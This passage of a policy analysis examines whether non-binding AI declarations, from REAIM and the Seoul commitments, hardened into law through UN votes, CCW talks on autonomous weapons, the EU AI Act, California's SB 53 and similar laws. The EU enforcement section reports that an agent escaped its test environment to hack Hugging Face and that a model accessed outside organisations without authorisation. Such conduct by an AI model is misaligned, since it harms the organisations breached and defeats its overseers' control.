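States held the informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, adding the new UN forum that Vestner and Cleobury discuss. On 30 October the First Committee approved a third resolution with 171 votes in favour, five more than a year earlier. Nguyen (2026) reports in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, on the South Korean government's website, that the resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. A committee vote only sends a text to the full Assembly, which in 2025 held its own vote in December, so the approval is not final, although the headline makes it sound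 so.

### What the resolutions bind

The UN General Assembly can instruct UN staff to organise a meeting or write a report, but it cannot require a defence ministry to test its software.

A General Assembly resolution can acquire legal weight indirectly through customary international law, the unwritten rules that develop when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice accepted that Assembly resolutions can be evidence of such a belief, but found that the resolutions it considered did not establish it, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained.

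The resolutions on military AI have few opponents, but these include the United States and Russia, whose practice would matter a great deal. The larger obstacle is that a plan to exchange views contains no rule of conduct that a state could come to regard as law. Where the sponsors did refer to law, they affirmed that existing international law applies to military AI, which creates no new duty. The resolutions clearly show REAIM's influence but fail the first test for hardening, which requires a binding instrument.

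In a separate 2025 resolution, the Assembly came closer to stating a rule. It demanded that "human control and oversight" be maintained over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions.

Britain, France and the United States voted against the UN text, although all three had promised in a joint statement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France had also endorsed the same rule in the Blueprint for Action. The UN text covers whole communications systems as well as the decision to launch, which may explain their votes. They may also have been willing to make the promise in a text they had helped to shape, but not to accept it as a demand from other states. A government that has endorsed a rule elsewhere may therefore not support a similar one at the UN.

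The UN's work on military AI has continued to grow. In summer 2026 UNIDIR set up a permanent centre on AI, peace and security, with funding from all five major nuclear powers, including the United States and Russia. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that the centre was about to launch a forum for governments, companies and experts. The United States has objected to UN control over AI but was evidently willing to fund UN research and discussion.

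### The proposals for a treaty on autonomous weapons

The CCW is a more likely source of binding rules because its parties can add protocols, though each protocol binds only the states that join it. In 1995 the parties banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them, and by May 2026, 111 of the 128 CCW parties had joined that protocol. The parties adopted their most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003.

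Many governments wanted the CCW review conference of November 2026 to start negotiating a protocol on autonomous weapons. On 29 October, 163 states voted in the First Committee to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Nine states abstained, including China. The Assembly's 2025 resolution had been less direct, asking the CCW parties to finish their preparatory work "with a view to future negotiations".

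The table compares the main proposals with the mandate that the conference adopted.

| Proposal | What states would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
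| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Mandate adopted | An "instrument", with its legal status undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The fullest account of the US proposal is a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). American officials argued that governments could implement a non-binding text without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology and military practice changed. They also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

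The first part of this argument is the standard case for soft law, and it is reasonable for a technology that changes quickly. But speed is a poor reason to prefer the American plan, even allowing for the time needed to ratify a treaty. The United States wanted until the end of 2029 for a first version and until 2031 to report to the next review conference, while the seven states wanted a draft treaty in one year.

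### How the conference reached its decision

In an interview for *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said Russia had blocked the conference's opening session over the European Union's right to speak. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, so they worked informally all week.

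Support for negotiations was broad. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that favoured a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. Under the consensus rule, these states still had to persuade Russia and the United States. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, an account by a critic of the outcome, describes how they repeatedly weakened the text to do so:

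1. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts of Schialer's proposal in square brackets, which mark wording that is still in dispute. "Consider and formulate" was now an alternative to "negotiate".
2. On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
3. During the night this became a protocol, then an instrument with a "presumption" that it would be a protocol, and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
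4. At about two in the morning, the draft was for states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, delegates had replaced the first with "elaborate" and removed the second.

Supporters of a treaty had already given up a guaranteed protocol before the last two changes to the mandate. Removing "prohibitions and restrictions" still mattered because it let states fulfil the mandate with a text that only explains how existing law applies. The practical effect of changing "negotiate" to "elaborate" is less obvious, though Russia's delegation reportedly insisted that it had no instructions to agree to any negotiations.

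The conference was due to end on Friday 20 November, but the delegates did not reach agreement until early on Saturday. The first headlines made the result sound firmer than it was. CNA's headline was at first *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), and about three hours later it was *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### What the new mandate requires

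The adopted final document, as summarised by 日本時事新聞, requires the CCW's group of experts to write an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The instrument should set out the principles and requirements of humanitarian law that apply to autonomous weapons and explain how states can carry them out. The group will also consider whether the law needs further development.

The group will meet for ten days a year in Geneva, starting on 1 March 2027. Its 2028 report must recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. States have no deadline for accepting any rule.

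The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", with some truth. The previous mandate only required the experts to formulate elements of an instrument, but now they have to write the instrument itself. They also can no longer avoid the question of legal form completely, because their report has to address it.

But the experts must also adopt that report by consensus, so the states that refused to negotiate a protocol in 2026 can refuse to recommend one in 2028. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and its assessment is the more accurate one on binding law. The mandate could lead to a protocol, another non-binding text like those of REAIM, or no agreement at all.

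Rauf expects the states most committed to a treaty to consider leaving the CCW if it remains blocked. They could follow the Oslo Process, in which governments went outside the UN to negotiate a treaty banning cluster munitions. He thinks the decision will depend partly on what the experts achieve in 2027 and 2028.

### Whether a protocol would harden the declarations

Even if the CCW parties adopted a protocol, it might not count as turning the commitments in the military declarations into legal obligations. That would depend first on how closely its content matched theirs. The experts' report of September 2026, which the review conference endorsed, gives some idea of what a protocol might contain.

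Under that report, states should operate autonomous weapons within a responsible human chain of command. They should limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and be able to deactivate the weapons where feasible. They should also guard against bias in data and AI models, and against automation bias in the people who use the weapons. The Political Declaration covers most of these subjects too, but the experts went further on limits to targets, time and area.

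However, the report overlaps with the Declaration only on weapons. The experts excluded systems where the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and the timing. A program that ranks people and buildings as targets for a commander to approve would therefore probably fall outside a protocol based on the report. So would the logistics, intelligence and recruitment software that the Declaration covers.

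The Red Cross also noted that the experts had not agreed on what any prohibition should cover. It wanted states to ban weapons that target people and weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict. The second ban had wide support but was dropped from the final report. A protocol limited to what the experts agreed would mostly restate principles that already bind states.

Influence would also be hard to prove, because the CCW group dealt with many of these ideas first. Its 2019 guiding principles included a "responsible chain of human command and control" and the rule that accountability cannot be transferred to machines. The United States used almost the same phrase about command in the Declaration in 2023, and the Blueprint repeated the point about machines in 2024. If a future protocol contains both ideas, the most likely source is the CCW's earlier work.

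### The Pentagon directive and the Declaration

A defence minister can make a measure of the Political Declaration binding domestically by issuing an order, without consensus among states. Again, the hardest part is showing that the Declaration was the reason for the order.

Directive 3000.09 passes the first two tests, since it binds the Pentagon's staff and closely matches several of the Declaration's measures. It fails the third because the Pentagon issued it before the Declaration.

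The similar wording also points to influence in the other direction, from American policy to the international text. The February 2023 draft of the Declaration included the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is also in the directive, but the November revision dropped it.

In their explanation of vote, American diplomats wrote that their military was the first in the world to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons and the first to adopt ethical principles for AI in its operations. They were boasting, but the main American policies did come before the Declaration.

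The Pentagon reissued the directive only three weeks before the first Declaration, so officials were probably working on both texts at the same time. Plans for the Declaration could have affected some of the directive's 2023 wording, but not its basic approach, which was already more than ten years old.

If much of the Declaration came from American policy, its main effect on domestic rules should be in other countries. Britain's 2024 rules on dependable AI are weak evidence of such an effect, because the Ministry of Defence was already implementing its own ethical principles.

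Governments that had no policy on military AI before 2023 would be better test cases. If one of them issued a binding order on, say, audits by its defence personnel, and its officials cited the Declaration as the reason, the order would pass all three tests. Such orders may exist without being publicly known, because the endorsing states do not have to notify anyone when they change their rules, and a defence ministry can issue an order without publishing it.

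## Whether the frontier commitments became legal obligations

The European Union, California, New York and South Korea have passed laws that require frontier developers to do much of what companies promised in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Parts of these laws closely match the commitments, but it is less clear whether the commitments influenced legislators. The EU had settled its rules before the companies signed, and California's legislature may have taken its ideas directly from company policies that predated the summit.

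### Four laws on frontier models

All four laws cover developers based on the computing power used to train a model, measured in operations, or individual calculations.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models on the EU market trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect models from cyberattack | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
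| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers as in California | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | $1 million per violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
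| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers of systems that reach about 10²⁶ operations and meet further risk criteria | Manage risks throughout a system's life, submit results to the ministry | 30 million won (about $20,000) | In force since January 2026, but fines mostly on hold |

A developer with a worldwide turnover of $10 billion could face a fine of up to $300 million in the EU, but about $20,000 in South Korea.

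### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Only the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk" overlap much with the Seoul commitments. These models are at least as capable as the most advanced ones and could significantly affect the EU market. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this category. The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it (METR, 2026).

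Article 55 gives the providers of these models four duties, which the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) quotes in full. Providers must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack. The article doesn't specify which tests to run, so the EU also has a Code of Practice with the details. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and the Commission published the final version in July 2025.

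The Code is voluntary. The European Commission states that the Code creates no duties beyond those in the Act, but companies that sign it can show compliance more simply. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole Code, plus xAI, which has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Nine of the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments are on this list: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The list includes none of the three Chinese companies that made the Seoul commitments.

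Meta refused to sign. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports that its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of "legal uncertainties" and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The Act still binds Meta, which has to show that it complies in some other way.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on schedule, on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the rules.

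The AI Office first used its powers on 24 August, when it sent formal requests for information to model providers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, Euronews reported on requests to OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Two incidents prompted these requests. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and could demand more, a power no one had under the Seoul commitments.

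Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* identifies a weak point in the Act, whose definition of a serious incident concerns AI systems rather than the models inside them. The Commission's guidelines extend the term to serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, but the guidelines are not binding. EU law imposes a binding duty to report incidents, but the limits of that duty are unsettled.

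### California, New York and the threat of pre-emption

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. They must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Only the state's attorney general can sue for civil penalties under the law.

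Some Californian legislators had wanted stricter rules. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that earlier proposals included third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds a similar pattern across the states, where the most ambitious bills failed and "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law".

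New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. The amendments bring the law close to California's and give New York's Department of Financial Services broad authority to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could therefore make the law's duties more detailed without a new statute.

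The federal government may try to override both laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department could challenge the RAISE Act. The order does not itself cancel any state law; that would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. According to CSIS, the US government has said it wants a federal framework that would override the state laws. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

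### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after the country co-hosted the Seoul summit. Article 32 imposes safety duties on high-performance AI. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes the draft rules under it, which require developers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to manage incidents.

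The Korean duties are legally binding, so they meet the first test for hardening, but for now a company risks little by neglecting them. A company that breaks the safety rules is fined only if it ignores an order to correct the problem, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. The US government's International Trade Administration reports that the science ministry is deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

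### The Seoul promises compared with the laws

The table compares the Seoul commitments with SB 53 and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the part of the EU Code that covers severe risks.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | Publish one before the Paris summit | Publish it online and review it every year | Give the AI Office the full text; publish a summary only where necessary |
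| Setting risk thresholds | Set the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable | Describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds | Define measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model has not reached |
| Reporting incidents to authorities | No specific promise | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Within two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
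| Halting if risk is too high | Do not develop or deploy the model if safeguards are inadequate | No express duty | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable |
| Changing the framework | Announce the change and give reasons | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | Record what changed and why, and send the update to the AI Office |

California's law comes closest to making the Seoul commitment to publish a framework a legal obligation. Companies faced no penalty for missing the Seoul deadline, but under California law a large developer that fails to publish a framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, whether or not it signed at Seoul. The developer also breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

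The EU Code gives the regulator more information than the Seoul commitments do, but it may give the public less. Mistral, for example, has signed the Code but never published the framework it promised at Seoul. If Mistral offers a model with systemic risk, it has to send the AI Office an unredacted framework, but it needs to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

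Both laws let companies write their own thresholds but limit which risks they can choose to cover. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Signatories of the EU Code must define tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also add a safety margin in case their tests underestimate the model or people find ways around the safeguards. At Seoul, companies did not promise a safety margin and could choose which severe risks to cover.

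**Reporting incidents.** Here legislators went beyond Seoul, where companies had promised only to share more detailed information with trusted actors "as appropriate". The laws differ in what they count as an incident. In California, the term covers:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, if someone dies or is injured as a result
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
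- a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A model that hacked a company without injuring anyone would probably fall outside this list. Under the EU Code, the developer must report any serious cyberattack by a model within five days.

The promise to halt, the strongest made at Seoul, has become law only in part. Under SB 53, a framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, but the law does not forbid a release. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) also notes that SB 53 covers reporting but does not give the state authority over deployment.

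SB 53 could still make a promise to halt enforceable indirectly. If a company's framework says it will stop at a certain threshold, the company has to comply. But the company can remove the promise if it publishes the new version with a justification. Several leading developers have already weakened such promises, so California has less to enforce.

If signatories of the EU Code find a model's risks unacceptable, they have to keep it off the market, restrict it or recall it, as necessary. Each company still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the Code is voluntary. But the Act's duty to reduce systemic risks is binding, and the Commission can restrict a model even if the company thinks it is safe, whereas the Seoul commitments left the final decision to companies.

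SB 53 is also clearer than the Seoul commitments about models that only a company's own staff use. Internal use does not count as "deploying" a model under SB 53, but a separate requirement says large developers must assess and manage the catastrophic risks from it.

### Did Seoul influence the EU rules?

The AI Act cannot have come from the Seoul commitments. The Commission proposed it in 2021, and negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, a month after Bletchley. EU governments gave final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day the companies announced their commitments. Bletchley could in principle have influenced the Act, but the EU was already negotiating rules for general-purpose models by then. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* points to a different international source, the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

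The evidence of influence is stronger for the Code of Practice. Work on it began in October 2024, and under Article 56 of the Act the drafters had to take international approaches into account. The first draft required companies to define a tier at which risk "would be considered intolerable absent appropriate safeguards". At Seoul, companies had promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The similar wording is probably not a coincidence, although the final Code uses "acceptable" and "not acceptable" instead.

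The Code has other links to the summits. Yoshua Bengio chaired the working group on technical safeguards, and one of his vice-chairs was Daniel Privitera, his co-author on the International AI Safety Report. The final Code also names the international network of safety institutes, which leaders had proposed at Seoul, as a possible source of information about risks.

These links do not prove that the drafters took the idea of thresholds from Seoul, because they could also have found it in company policies. But the links make it likely that the summits shaped some of the guidance on how to comply with the Act, though the binding duties themselves have an older origin.

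### Did Seoul influence the state laws and the Korean Act?

California's SB 53 is unusually direct evidence that a voluntary practice influenced a law, because legislators gave voluntary frameworks as one reason for it. In the law's findings, they wrote that major developers had already made the frameworks "an industry best practice" but that some were not reporting enough, so they wanted mandatory, standardised reporting.

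But the bill's findings do not mention Seoul. They cite a report by California's expert group on frontier AI, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* traces the bill to that report and to an earlier Californian proposal. METR records that companies began publishing safety policies in September 2023, before the Bletchley and Seoul summits. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), the Seoul commitments themselves drew on the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The legislators may therefore have drawn on the same company policies as the summit's organisers.

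Even so, the Seoul summit probably helped. Those three companies had frameworks before the summit, which gave other developers a deadline and a reason to publish their own. By December 2025, 12 companies had frameworks. It would have been harder to call frameworks an industry best practice if only three companies had published one.

The companies' own interests also matter. Anthropic supported SB 53, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. A developer that already has a framework has relatively little more to do to comply, and it benefits if its competitors have to publish one too.

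New York's legislators amended the RAISE Act to match California's law, so any influence the Seoul commitments had on the final version came at least partly through California's law. South Korea passed its law soon after hosting the summit, but the timing alone is weak evidence of influence, and Korean legislators had been discussing AI bills before the summits began.

SB 53's duty to publish a framework is the best example of a frontier commitment becoming a legal obligation. It closely matches the Seoul promise and openly builds on the voluntary practice that Seoul helped to spread. The EU's duties are stronger, but the summits influenced them less.

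### Exceptions for military use and national security

These laws exempt most military uses of AI. The EU Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same general-purpose model to the public and to an army still has to meet the Act's duties for that model, but the army's targeting system would be outside the law. South Korea has a similar exclusion for AI used only for defence or national security.

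California's SB 53 has less obvious exceptions. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government". If American forces used a frontier model in a lawful attack that killed 100 people, the deaths would not count under that definition. The law also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a Pentagon contract prohibited a company from reporting an incident, the company might not have to report it to California.

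Secrecy rules create another gap. Developers can remove information from the documents they publish in California to protect national security, but they must explain the removal as far as they can and keep the full version for five years. Signatories of the EU Code must normally give the AI Office an unredacted report on each model, but they can withhold details if national security laws require it. European regulators might therefore learn little about an American model's classified uses.

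### No treaty, and more voluntary promises

No frontier summit text has led to a binding agreement between states. The closest candidate is the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024. Negotiations began before the Bletchley summit, and the convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not require states to set thresholds for dangerous models. Governments have instead turned the company promises into legal obligations through domestic and EU law, so if a state tolerates an unsafe developer, other states have no commitment they can enforce against it.

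Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in November that the European Union was considering a global AI deal after the US midterm elections. The newest steps outside the EU are voluntary.

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, after the auditors are supposed to be in place.

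All of these companies except SpaceX also signed the Seoul commitments, which did not require outside audits. Promising to use an outside auditor is therefore a stronger commitment, and California's legislature left such a requirement out of SB 53. The value of the audits will depend on what the auditors can examine and whether they can publish their findings. The accord is voluntary, but a company that falsely claimed to have an auditor could face a deception case in the United States.

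The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Andy Burnham would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact", an agreement between governments on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The EU Code already includes disclosure and independent checks in some form, so the compact could spread these practices to countries that have no such rules. But Burnham has called for agreed principles rather than a treaty. Britain itself still has no dedicated law on frontier models, three years after it hosted the first frontier summit. Burnham has indicated that the international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

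## Whether declarations lead to binding rules or replace them

Burnham's plan puts international principles first and a British law later. Many supporters of declarations on AI similarly expect non-binding promises to help bring about stronger rules. Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons, however, have long suspected that governments make such promises to avoid a treaty.

### The stepping-stone argument

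The argument that declarations lead to binding rules has three premises:

1. Declarations give governments and companies shared terms and get them used to working together.
2. Lawmakers reuse those terms and methods when they write binding rules.
3. Without the declarations, binding rules would come later or not at all.

CNAS called the Political Declaration "a blueprint for a growing consensus on military use of AI". In a November 2023 press release, the State Department described it as "an important step in building an international framework of responsibility". Both hoped for stronger norms, which can develop for decades without becoming law, but neither predicted a treaty.

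American officials came closest to the full argument in *State Department response to Breaking Defense* (2023), a set of written answers to a defence news site. They were discussing a different text, though, a proposal on autonomous weapons that the United States and several allies had made in the CCW. They wrote that clarifying how humanitarian law applies was "the very work that would be necessary to responsibly develop a legally binding instrument". They thought states wanting a treaty should support the proposal, even if only as "an intermediate step".

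REAIM's vocabulary reached the General Assembly, which is good evidence that declarations spread shared terms. However, some of the Declaration's terms, such as the human chain of command, came from the CCW talks. The habit of working together has lasted less well, since there is no public record of the Declaration's working groups meeting after January 2025.

The best evidence that lawmakers reuse voluntary practice comes from California, where legislators cited the companies' safety frameworks as a reason for requiring them. The military evidence is worse for the view that declarations lead to binding rules. In September 2026 the CCW's experts finished a report that could become the basis of a treaty, but Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes that weakened it. The final version omits earlier references to design and development,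 and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

Reliability and traceability are two of the five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted for its own AI in 2020, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*. The Political Declaration also covers development and includes measures on testing and auditable documentation. It is unclear which state demanded each deletion from the CCW report, but the United States accepted the report without several ideas that it had promoted for years in non-binding form. A government may agree to a term in a declaration because it creates no duty there, then resist the same term in a text that might become law.

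The "intermediate step" has not led to negotiations either. In 2023 the State Department objected to treaty talks on the grounds that states had "basic disagreements" about which weapons they were discussing and what the problem was. By September 2026 the experts had agreed on a description of these weapons and on the need for human control and judgement to comply with the law. Two months later, American diplomats still opposed negotiating a treaty. This shows that preparatory work doesn't guarantee negotiations. It doesn't prove that the officials of 2023 were insincere, because the administration had changed in the meantime.

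It is harder to know what would have happened without the declarations. The EU was already writing rules for general-purpose models before the Bletchley summit, so at least some binding rules did not depend on a summit promise. In California, the voluntary frameworks probably sped up the law, because legislators could point to working examples.

Military treaties do not always need years of voluntary measures first. Human Rights Watch told the CCW in March 2023 that like-minded countries could negotiate a strong treaty outside it in 15 months or less if they made decisions by vote. A declaration can also speed up treaty negotiations. Governments began the Oslo Process on cluster munitions in February 2007 with a short declaration in which they promised to conclude a treaty by 2008, and they did. The Political Declaration contains no such promise or date.

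### The displacement argument

The argument that declarations replace binding rules also has three premises:

1. States that oppose a treaty prefer declarations.
2. A declaration lets them say that they are already doing enough.
3. Support for a treaty falls.

Human Rights Watch's *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons GGE Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) makes the fullest case that declarations can replace binding rules. Mary Wareham delivered it less than three weeks after the first REAIM summit. She said that voluntary measures might appeal to countries that oppose new law but "want to appear as though they are 'doing something.'" She also feared that the American and Dutch texts could encourage more investment in autonomous weapons.

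Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration as international momentum for new Treaty* (2023) makes a similar case. The campaign noted that the United States had announced the Declaration a week before a conference in Costa Rica, where Latin American and Caribbean governments were expected to call for treaty negotiations. The campaign also saw the Declaration as a retreat because it prohibits no autonomous weapons, whereas the United States and five allies had recognised in their joint CCW proposal that some must be prohibited.

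Campaigners raised this objection before the Declaration existed. In a statement for the same campaign, Human Rights Watch (2019) rejected "guiding principles, declarations, guidelines, codes of conduct" and more committees as the answer. Their argument was therefore not based on what happened after 2023, although they had watched states propose voluntary measures for years. They still make the same argument. Human Rights Watch (2024) told the CCW that the time for such measures "has passed", and Stop Killer Robots (2026) went to A Coruña to ask for laws instead of "unenforceable guidelines".

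Some treaty opponents prefer texts that add no new law. *Twelve Countries Say No to Banning Autonomous Weapons* (Fleck, 2026) lists 12 opponents, using data from Stop Killer Robots' research team. Six of them had endorsed the Political Declaration by November 2023: Australia, Estonia, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In May 2023, seven states proposed draft articles in the CCW meant to clarify existing law. All seven states except Canada are on Fleck's list.

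The other six opponents are Belarus, India, Israel, North Korea, Poland and Russia, none of which had endorsed the Declaration by then. Russia held out longest against negotiations at the CCW in November 2026, and had no declaration to cite as an excuse.

### Do endorsers support a treaty less?

If a declaration replaces a treaty, the governments that endorsed it should be less interested in treaty negotiations than other governments. The table shows the endorsers' later positions on autonomous weapons. It covers the governments on the list that the U.S. State Department (2023) issued in November 2023, plus Austria, which had joined by March 2024.

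| Record | Position of the Declaration's endorsers |
|---|---|
| First Committee vote, 2023 | Türkiye abstained and none voted against |
| First Committee vote, 2024 | Abstainers included Latvia, Lithuania, Romania and Türkiye |
| Call for CCW negotiations, September 2025 | At least 19 of the 42 states that joined were endorsers |
| List of treaty opponents, January 2026 | Six of the 12 were endorsers |
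| First Committee vote, October 2026 | Only the United States voted against |

The early votes are weak evidence of support for a treaty. According to the United Nations, the 2023 resolution called for states' views and a report from the secretary-general, so a government could vote for it without wanting new law. None of the six endorsers on Fleck's list voted against the resolution or abstained. The 2024 abstentions that Human Rights Watch (2024) recorded came mostly from states near Russia and do not show a wider move away from the subject.

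Joining the 2025 call for negotiations was a clearer commitment. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* lists all 42 states that joined. Of these, 19 endorsed the Declaration, including France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Malawi. They make up about a third of the 58 states that eventually endorsed it. Of the nearly 140 states that did not endorse it, at most 23, or about one in six, joined the call.

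Endorsers were therefore about twice as likely as other states to call for negotiations, but they were also more likely to be on the list of treaty opponents. This is probably because the endorsers include many countries with active diplomats in Geneva. At least 14 of the countries that spoke most often at the CCW experts' meeting in March 2026 had endorsed the Declaration, judging by the list in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The comparison therefore doesn't show that the Declaration increased support for a treaty, but it gives no sign that endorsing it reduced that support.

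The records of France and Austria are particularly hard to reconcile with the displacement argument. At a CCW session in 2018, Stop Killer Robots counted France among five states that explicitly rejected treaty negotiations. France endorsed the Declaration in 2023 and joined the call for negotiations in 2025. Austria led one of the Declaration's working groups and also sponsored the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) lists Belgium, the Dominican Republic, Ireland, Malta and San Marino among the 2025 resolution's co-sponsors, and all five had endorsed the Declaration.

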